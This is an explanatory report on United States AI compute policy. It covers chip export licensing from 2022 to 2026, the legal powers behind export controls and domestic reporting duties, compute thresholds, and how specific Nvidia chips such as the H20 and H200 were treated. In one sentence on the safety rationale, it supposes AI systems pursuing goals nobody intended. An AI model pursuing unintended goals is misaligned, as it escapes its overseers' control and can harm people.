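# Chip denial abroad and light oversight at home in United States AI compute policy

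## What compute policy controls, and the reasons given for it

In AI policy, *compute* means the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, together with the specialised chips that supply it. Governments try to influence compute by subsidising chip factories, paying for research supercomputers, restricting exports and requiring companies to report on large AI projects. The United States has relied most on export restrictions. Since October 2022 companies have needed a federal licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and until January 2026 the government refused these licences by default. An American developer needs no federal licence to buy the same chips or to train a model on them. The government required reports on the very largest models from October 2023 until January 2025.

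The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls and justifies them on national security grounds. Many researchers who favour compute policy have a different purpose: preventing catastrophes from AI, regardless of who builds it. Chipmakers and AI companies have money at stake both at home and abroad. Any assessment of the policy depends largely on which of these purposes it serves.

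### Operations, training runs and clusters

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers. Its developer shows it data, measures its errors, slightly adjusts the numbers and repeats. Each step of simple arithmetic in this process, such as a single multiplication, is an *operation* (often written FLOP, for floating-point operation). The whole computation that produces a model is a *training run*. Its size is the total number of operations, whereas a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second.

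Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At that speed, one H100 would need more than 3,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for the 2023 reporting duty. A hundred thousand H100s would need about twelve days at peak speed, or more realistically a month, because chips in real runs operate well below their peak.

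Chips can share a job like this only if fast networking joins them into a single system, called a *cluster*. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The largest site now known, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, has that of about 700,000. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $35 billion and its electrical capacity at 1.1 gigawatts.

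Developers pay for more compute because it has fairly regularly produced better models. As compute, data and model size grow, a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Particular skills are harder to forecast from the curve. In early 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with as many as 10^26 operations. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, has since used about 5 × 10^26, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

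The number of operations used to train a model is still only a rough measure of what it can do, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A law with a *compute threshold*, a number of operations above which a duty applies, would have missed those models if it set the threshold at 10^26. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. A reply in the thread noted that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. The disclosure weakens the case for fixed thresholds more than the case that chips matter, because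 a developer with efficient algorithms still gains from having more chips to run them on. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### Why chips are a handle for policy

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the usual case for regulating AI through its hardware. Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and removing the original achieves little once someone has downloaded a paper or dataset. A chip is a physical object that only one company can use at a time, and whoever holds it can shut a user out by cutting the connection.

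Large clusters are also hard to hide because they need industrial buildings, cooling, permits and as much electricity as a small city. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project tracks their construction through satellite images and permit records. But a determined government could build underground, and a photograph of a data centre cannot show which models its owner is training, or whether the machines are doing AI work at all. A regulator needs information from the owner or the developer to find that out.

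Chips can also be counted and measured, unlike the talent of a research team. An official can write a rule in terms of a chip's speed, memory or the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, and an inspector can check whether a chip complies.

Another reason is that the supply chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government with influence over a handful of firms could therefore affect most of the world's supply. Some of that concentration has since weakened. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google has built up a very large stock of chips of its own design. It also reports that Huawei overtook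 Nvidia during 2025 as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, after tighter American controls on the H20 chip interrupted Nvidia's official exports. The Huawei case illustrates an old objection to export controls, that they give the target a reason to build its own supply.

Most AI chips at any moment are running finished models for users. The argument for intervening earlier, during training, is that a government has the best chance of noticing a model while it is being trained on a large cluster. Running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a regulator has little hope of finding every copy. Thieves can also steal the model, or its developer can publish it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment cannot by themselves guard against the worst harms, and that rules on development have to supplement them.

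### Owning a chip and renting one

Most developers rent chips from a cloud provider and use them over a network. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading *frontier developers*, companies that train the most capable models of their time. Both rent almost all the compute they use, so a register of chip owners would list very little of it under their names.

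A Chinese company that rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre imports nothing, and for years it was unclear whether controls on shipments applied. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that renting gave China a way around the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or compute rented abroad.

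*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States also hosts most of the world's AI supercomputer performance, with China second. Export rules, however strict, don't restrict how American companies use their chips at home. Anyone worried mainly about the largest training runs therefore has to ask what the government knows about developers inside the country and what it can require of them.

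### Who obtains chips, and what they do with them

A government can control access to chips, by deciding who obtains them, or their use, by setting conditions on what people do with them. An export licence mainly controls access. Officials decide before the chip leaves the country and do not need to know about any particular training run. A duty to report a training run, test a model or stay below a limit controls use, and it works only if the regulator can find out what happens inside the computing cluster.

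The distinction between access and use only partly matches the one between foreign and domestic policy. American *outward controls*, the rules that limit what foreign persons or places may obtain, began with access and have moved towards use. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, for instance, whether a licence is needed depends on whom a foreign data centre serves. *Domestic oversight*, which means imposing duties on developers who train models in the United States or inspecting their work, has concerned only use. The government has not rationed chips among American companies. If anything, it has given them priority. The January 2026 conditions for sales to China, printed in the Federal Register, require that exports not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers.

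### Three rationales and what each predicts

The *safety rationale* is that government should control compute to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, whoever builds it. Its proponents worry about engineered pathogens, destructive cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Some of these dangers could arise while only the developer is using a model. None of them depends on the developer's nationality, so a government acting on this rationale would supervise the largest domestic training runs at least as closely as it restricts foreign ones. Because the United States has most of the world's compute, its government would put domestic oversight first. It would deny chips to foreign developers without adequate safeguards, and would have reason to ease restrictions on those that accepted inspection.

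A person can also support denying chips to China on safety grounds if they believe that Chinese developers are less careful, or that an American lead would give developers time to be cautious. Rules at home are still needed in either case, because the developers in the lead won't use that time for caution unless something makes them.

The *national-security rationale* for controlling compute is to keep a military, intelligence or strategic advantage over rival states. The government itself gives this reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it wants to prevent. (The document uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.) It exempts commercial recommender systems, the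 software that picks what shoppers and social media users see, on the ground that they pose less of a threat. Abroad, a government acting on this rationale would deny compute to rivals, give allies easier terms and make exceptions for harmless uses. At home, it would be reluctant to slow American developers, but it would still want to see powerful models early, especially ones useful for hacking, and to keep foreign spies from stealing them.

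The *commercial rationale* treats compute policy as a means to protect the sales, market share or growth of American companies. At home, it favors placing few duties on those companies. Abroad, the policy it favors depends on the company, because a chip designer loses revenue when it cannot sell to China, while an American AI developer may gain if its Chinese competitors cannot buy chips. Officials often cite commerce and security together. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, commits the agency to promoting American technology around the world while keeping sensitive parts of it from being used against the country.

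The combination of strict export controls and light domestic rules is therefore weak evidence of motive. Light domestic rules fit the national-security and commercial rationales equally well. Denying chips abroad fits the national-security rationale and, with an extra premise, safety or the interests of AI developers. Cases in which the rationales support different decisions are more informative, such as a chip sale that would earn money but strengthen a rival, or a safety test that would lower a risk but delay an American product. Official wording should also be discounted somewhat, since an export agency has strong reason to cite national security whatever its political superiors' motives were.

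### The asymmetry and its dates

The federal government has used binding licences to restrict foreign buyers but has relied on voluntary arrangements with domestic developers, apart from a reporting duty that lasted about fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order behind that duty in January 2025, and his June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to advanced models while ruling out mandatory approval before release, according to a client briefing by the law firm Linklaters (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies rather than regulation in September 2026. States, however, have imposed binding duties on developers.

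| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips bound for China | Tighter abroad |
| October 2023 | Wider chip rules; reports on training runs above 10^26 operations | Tighter abroad and at home |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme; end of the reporting duty | Tighter abroad on paper, looser at home |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, with a preference for light regulation | Looser at home |
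| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some chips sold to China | Looser abroad |
| June 2026 | Voluntary early government access to advanced models | Voluntary at home |
| November 2026 | Licences where foreign data centres supply much compute to Chinese companies | Tighter abroad |

The United States has denied chips to other countries less consistently than the word "denial" implies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it never did. In November 2025 it suspended for one year a rule that had extended restrictions to the affiliates of certain blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Two months later, for a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200, it gave up the *presumption of denial*, under which it refused applications unless the applicant showed exceptional grounds. The H200 is more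 advanced than the H20, which the government had restricted the year before. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions attached to the change include sufficient supply in the United States and independent testing there.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes controls that have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022 but with a clear long-term trend. The November 2026 rule supports that reading, but the H200 decision counts against it. The claim that the United States denies chips abroad while overseeing compute lightly at home therefore needs to be tested rule by rule, with attention to the year.

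Some of the swings may have little to do with any of the three rationales. In November 2026 Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The two governments had a fragile trade truce at the time.

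## Why the law makes exports easier to restrict than domestic training

The same chip can need a licence for Shanghai but not for Texas because a sale to Shanghai is an export, and Congress has long let officials decide which exports to allow. The Supreme Court held in 1904, in *Buttfield v. Stranahan*, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. An American company running computers in its own building has a much stronger legal position, and the government needs a statute written for the purpose to restrict it.

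### The export power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president, acting mainly through BIS, control exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Act has no expiry date and covers the first shipment out of the United States, later shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. It does not cover a sale between two American companies at home.

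BIS uses this power mainly through the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes a type of product by its technical properties and gives a reason for controlling it. That reason determines which destinations require a licence. The main entry for AI chips, 3A090, dates from October 2022. A separate policy sets whether officials presume approval, presume denial or judge each application on its facts. BIS can therefore change what needs a licence or how hard the licence is to get. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that relaxed restrictions on chip sales to China, made licences easier to get, but exporters of those chips still have to apply for them.

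A section of the Act on "emerging and foundational technologies" sets out a more formal route onto the list, in which several agencies identify a technology and the public can comment, but this can be slow. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that a rule based on that section, listed in the government's spring 2025 agenda, reached White House reviewers only in June 2026. For AI chips, BIS relied on its general power to list items, which doesn't require those steps. BIS can also restrict a named company by adding it to a blacklist called the Entity List, restrict a use, such as work on weapons, or impose a licence requirement on a single exporter by letter. Nvidia learned by letter in August 2022 that it needed licences to send its best chips to China, weeks before the rule was published.

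Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 when they write rules. They publish a proposal, take comments, respond to the important ones and then issue a final rule, which anyone it harms can challenge in court as arbitrary. The process often takes more than a year. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from nearly all of the Act's requirements, including those on public comment and judicial review. The president must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but does not need their consent.

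The exemption is much older than the concern about AI. The 1979 export law has almost the same wording in its U.S. Code provision, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, noted that the 1979 law was the only major export control statute to shield the Commerce Department from this kind of review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often issues an *interim final rule*, which takes effect at once, and collects comments afterwards. It issued the original October 2022 chip controls this way, as well as the rule that followed them, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the remote-access rule on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later, with comments due by January 19, 2027. BIS can suspend rules just as quickly, as it did in November 2025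 with the affiliates rule, which was six weeks old.

Companies can still sue, but on few grounds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese yarn maker on the Entity List could not use the ordinary grounds for review, so it argued that the Commerce Department had acted entirely outside its powers. The federal appeals court in Washington said such claims rarely succeed and refused to suspend the listing. Companies can also bring constitutional claims despite the exemption, and an accused exporter gets a formal hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty.

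The penalties for violating export controls are large. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of $1 million per violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, so an illegal shipment of $100 million in chips could cost the exporter $200 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which a chipmaker with customers around the world might fear more than the fine.

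### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives the president a second power directed abroad. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The government can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Maximum penalties are similar to those for export violations. When an earlier export law lapsed in 2001, presidents used IEEPA to keep the export regulations in force for 17 years, until Congress passed the 2018 Act.

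IEEPA is hard to apply to domestic training runs. If an American company trains a model on its own chips for American customers, officials would struggle to identify either a foreign threat or a foreign property interest. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that the numbers that make up a trained model are informational materials too. No court has settled this question, which does not arise for chips.

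### The power to demand information at home

No federal statute lets an agency license a training run or stop one because the model might be dangerous. In 2023, when the Biden administration required reports on the largest runs, it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to keep the armed forces supplied. The parts of the act in force today let the president put government orders first, pay companies to expand production and, under section 705, collect information.

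Section 705 gives the president broad power to demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Before starting an inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that adequate data don't already exist elsewhere in government. They must keep a company's answers confidential if it asks, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence.

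The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long used section 705 to conduct compulsory industry surveys. Its regulations require a company to answer completely by the deadline, even if the company has a confidentiality agreement with a customer. BIS can exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year, which could matter for a new, well-funded AI laboratory. If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is a crime, but the maximum penalty under section 705 is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that rents a data centre worth billions, so the threat of contempt of court probably matters more.

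The larger weakness is that section 705 gives officials no power to order a developer to stop, improve its security or delay release, even if the developer reports that its unfinished model can help a novice build a biological weapon. Officials could warn other agencies, put pressure on the company or ask Congress for a new law.

Title I of the Defense Production Act, which covers priorities and allocations, comes closest to a direct control on domestic compute. To control how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. A president could conceivably make that finding for AI chips in wartime. A court would probably be sceptical if the president used Title I to slow down a risky model, because that would use a power for securing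 supply to restrict demand. A pending bill would narrow Title I further, to declared emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

The Defense Production Act also keeps expiring. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, it lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to December 11, 2026, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported in September that the bill had become law. A pending bill would renew the act to 2031. Its House committee approved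 it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. The information power in section 705 would last two years beyond a lapse, but the act would still be an awkward basis for a permanent reporting system.

### Objections to using the Act for AI

Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the reporting duty was about to take effect. Critics argued that the administration was using a procurement law to regulate, and had turned a power to survey industrial capacity into the start of a licensing system. The Act is about production, they said, and the government was neither short of AI models nor trying to buy more. A study of industrial capacity is also usually done once, whereas the 2023 order called for continuing reports, including safety test results.

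The administration had a reasonable answer in the statute's text. Section 705 expressly allows the president to require reports and leaves much to presidential discretion. Military and intelligence agencies plan to use advanced AI, so whether American developers can build it reliably and protect it from theft matters to defence. I would not extend the argument much further. Questions about the size of a computing cluster or the security of a model fit an industry study fairly well, but questions about whether a chatbot treats users fairly would not.

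In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains more generally that presidents of both parties have kept expanding the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. He mostly objects to spending, but a broad reading of "defence" supports requiring companies to answer questions as readily as it supports grants.

### What a president cannot do alone

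An executive order is an instruction to the government. It can bind a private company only if the Constitution or an Act of Congress gives the president power over that company. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. At the time, the Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met the Act's conditions. Congress let that power expire the following year.

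A president who ordered AI developers to obtain a licence before training would also lack a specific law authorising the requirement. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market because Congress passed a law requiring approval, but Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI models. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for an agency to rely on an older statute instead. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A scheme that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to license the country's most valuable technology companies would be clearly vulnerable to legal challenge.

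Domestic training is harder to restrict mainly because the government has less authority to order companies to act, and slow procedure is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. Rules under the Defense Production Act, like export rules, are exempt from the ordinary comment process. The Act has its own comment requirement, but officials can waive it when the need is urgent, although companies keep their right to judicial review. In December 2026, the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) took effect under the Act on the day it was published, with comments to follow.

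### Free speech

Developers can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Some of the most useful precedents come from export control. In the 1990s the government required licences to publish encryption software abroad, and programmers sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of a federal appeals court found that the licensing system was a *prior restraint*, meaning a requirement of official permission before speaking, which American courts almost never allow. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected expression.

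Applied to AI, the argument is that a model is software that produces text or images, so requiring a licence to release it amounts to requiring a licence to publish. The reply is that nobody reads billions of model weights to learn what the programmer thinks, as people can with source code. A rule aimed at a model's ability to design a pathogen also targets what the model does, regardless of the opinions it produces. *Junger* gives this reply some support, because the court accepted that what code does when it runs may give the government more room to regulate it.

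Reporting duties raise a different problem because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. But those reports were public and concerned contested opinions, whereas a confidential statement of how many chips a company used looks more like the factual filings businesses routinely make to regulators. The speech objection is therefore strongest against rules on what models may say, weaker against limits on release, and weaker still against reports on training runs.

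Chip controls mostly avoid First Amendment problems, because a processor is not speech and foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The government briefly adopted an export control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, but a November 2026 rule removed the classification for model weights from the control list.

### How much the law explains

The law accounts for much of the gap between strict chip export controls and light domestic oversight from 2022 to 2024. A president could block chip exports to China within days, backed by heavy penalties, but would have needed Congress to stop a dangerous training run in Texas. Even an administration that cared only about catastrophic risk would therefore have ended up with stricter rules abroad than at home.

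The law does not explain why Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty in January 2025. Section 705 was in force, the Act did not lapse until about eight months later, and no court had ruled against using the section for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has continued to use the power elsewhere. In February 2026 it cited section 705 as the basis for making companies keep records of defence-priority transactions for at least three years. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) reports that in November BIS and the Pentagon began surveying roughly 500 manufacturers about 3D printing, also under section 705. BIS surveys commonly ask about research, capital equipment, suppliers and customers, and a questionnaire on AI developers' chips and training plans would be much the same.

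The administration dropped the standing duty to report safety tests altogether. A defender of the decision could fairly say that such a duty is unusual while a single survey is ordinary, but that is a reason to narrow the duty, not to drop it. The administration has also been willing to use the Act for other purposes. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. Those payments use a different part of the Act, so they prove nothing about section 705, but they make it hard to believe that a narrow view of national defence held officials back.

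The June 2026 executive order includes a clause against mandatory approval, licensing and permits, quoted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The clause mainly records a policy preference, because the president could not have created a general licensing system by executive order. For exports, by contrast, the 2018 Act supported both a presumption of denial in 2022 and case-by-case review in 2026. Congress could grant the missing domestic powers, and members have introduced bills to do so, but none had become law by early December 2026.

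## Chip export licensing from 2022 to 2026

The United States tightened its chip export rules in October 2022, October 2023 and January 2025, and restricted one more chip in April 2025. It loosened them in May 2025, July 2025 and January 2026. Guidance in May 2026 was officially a clarification but probably tightened the rules in practice.

### How a chip comes under control

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip's speed, its computing power per square millimetre of silicon, its destination and the location of the buyer's headquarters.

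The rules measure speed as *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. Chips usually work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the score is roughly the same at either length. Where the scores differ, the highest counts. The speed is the theoretical maximum, and a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Exporters leave out the speed gained from sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some zeros. Nvidia's advertised speeds often include this gain, which doubles them.

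A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the upper control category. Customers could easily get around a limit on speed alone by buying more of the smaller chips and connecting them. The rules therefore also test *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the processing silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is in the upper category if its density is at least 5.92. A lower category, with lighter rules, covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

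The table applies these tests to three Nvidia chips, using the company's rated speeds and approximate silicon areas. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
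| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8,000 |

The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, and the B200's is more than seven times. Nvidia designed the H20 for China. The chip's TPP is 32 points below the lower category, and its density is just under the 3.2 that would have brought it under the controls. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H200 with much of the arithmetic capacity switched off, which lowers both its speed and its density.

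TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Bandwidth often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model for users, and the H20's bandwidth is close to the H200's. A chip can therefore pass the speed and density tests and still be very useful to a Chinese AI company.

US export controls also have to cover chips that never enter the country, because TSMC makes Nvidia's best processors in Taiwan. The *foreign direct product rule* extends US export law to foreign-made items whose makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory does, so a shipment of H200s from Taiwan directly to Shanghai needs an American licence.

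### October 2022 and October 2023

The October 2022 rule created the first controls on AI chips as a class. It restricted only chips that met the same 4,800 TPP threshold and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992. Licence applications for China faced a presumption of denial. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists only three licence exceptions (RPL, GOV and TSU), which cover such things as replacement parts and certain government uses.

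The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens without regard for human rights. It did not rely on controls on military use alone because, it said, China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell where a product would end up.

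Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its main chips with slower connections to other chips. Both did arithmetic at full speed, but their connections fell below the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second, so they needed no licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed condition and adding the density test. BIS said it aimed to further restrict China's access to technology that could modernise its military. The update also widened the presumption of denial to cover Macau and every country in Country Group D:5, the export rules' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, there were 22 such countries. Exports to some other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, also began to require licences, but officials would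 normally approve them.

The most important change was that, from November 17, 2023, a controlled chip needed a licence for any destination outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needed a licence to buy H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company did not.

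BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that others would stop legitimate trade out of caution. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. BIS agreed that unilateral controls could put American companies at a disadvantage, and said it was keeping the rules as narrow as it could. The constituent's warning seems more plausible now, given Huawei's growth, although Chinese subsidies for chipmaking began well before the controls. BIS answered a request for a longer transition by saying that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

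### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier rules had restricted exports to particular destinations, but this one required a licence to export upper-category chips to any country, with exceptions. BIS said the rule was meant to regulate the spread of the most advanced models and large computing clusters to protect national security and foreign policy interests.

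The rule effectively sorted countries into three groups. Buyers from 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips without individual licences if they gave certain assurances. China and the other embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries got a fixed allocation. *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, puts that allocation at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. At 15,832 TPP per H200, this is about 50,000 chips, or half of one leading data centre of mid-2024. BIS would presume approval up to the limit and refuse applications beyond it, but a government that gave security assurances could have its allocation doubled. A single customer could also receive about 1,700 H200s a year without a licence.

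Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, with limits on where they put their computing power. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. No more than a quarter could go outside the group of allies and partners, and no more than 7 percent to any one country outside that group.

The rule also controlled the export of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Earlier rules had covered only the hardware and related technology. The new rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer has not published them) if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Companies from the United States and its partners had an exception for some transfers. BIS exempted published models and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, presumably because there is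 little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone can download. The control would have shrunk as published models improved. It applied only to moving weights abroad and did not restrict training.

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the duties took effect, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The decision formally loosened the policy, but most exporters had never had to comply with it.

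BIS also promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but by June 2026 it had published neither (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The regulation was therefore still on the books, even though BIS had announced that companies should ignore it. Rosenbaum and Levitt also describe a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The finding had little practical effect because the auditors cannot make BIS enforce anything.

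### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, which had been legal to sell because it fell below every threshold. It left the thresholds unchanged and told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or connection bandwidth, now needed a licence for China. Nvidia told investors that the government's reason was that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

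The administration reversed itself in July, when Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Neither argument resolved the concern about supercomputers that officials had raised three months earlier.

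In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. This raised a legal problem because the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law prohibits fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. The arrangement had little effect because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

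### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The announcement followed a meeting with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

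The government collects the money as an import tariff. Baker McKenzie explains that the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, incur a 25 percent duty and then leave for China. Chips imported for American data centres' own supply chain or for domestic manufacturing are exempt. This route gives the payment a stronger legal basis than the H20 arrangement had, though a court could still decide that a duty on goods merely passing through is in effect an export tax. It also explains why the new licensing policy favours only shipments from the United States. An H200 sent directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

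The move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review took effect on January 15, 2026, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have chosen the first number to admit AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. The B200 exceeds both limits. To qualify, the exporter must meet several conditions set by the Bureau of Industry and Security:

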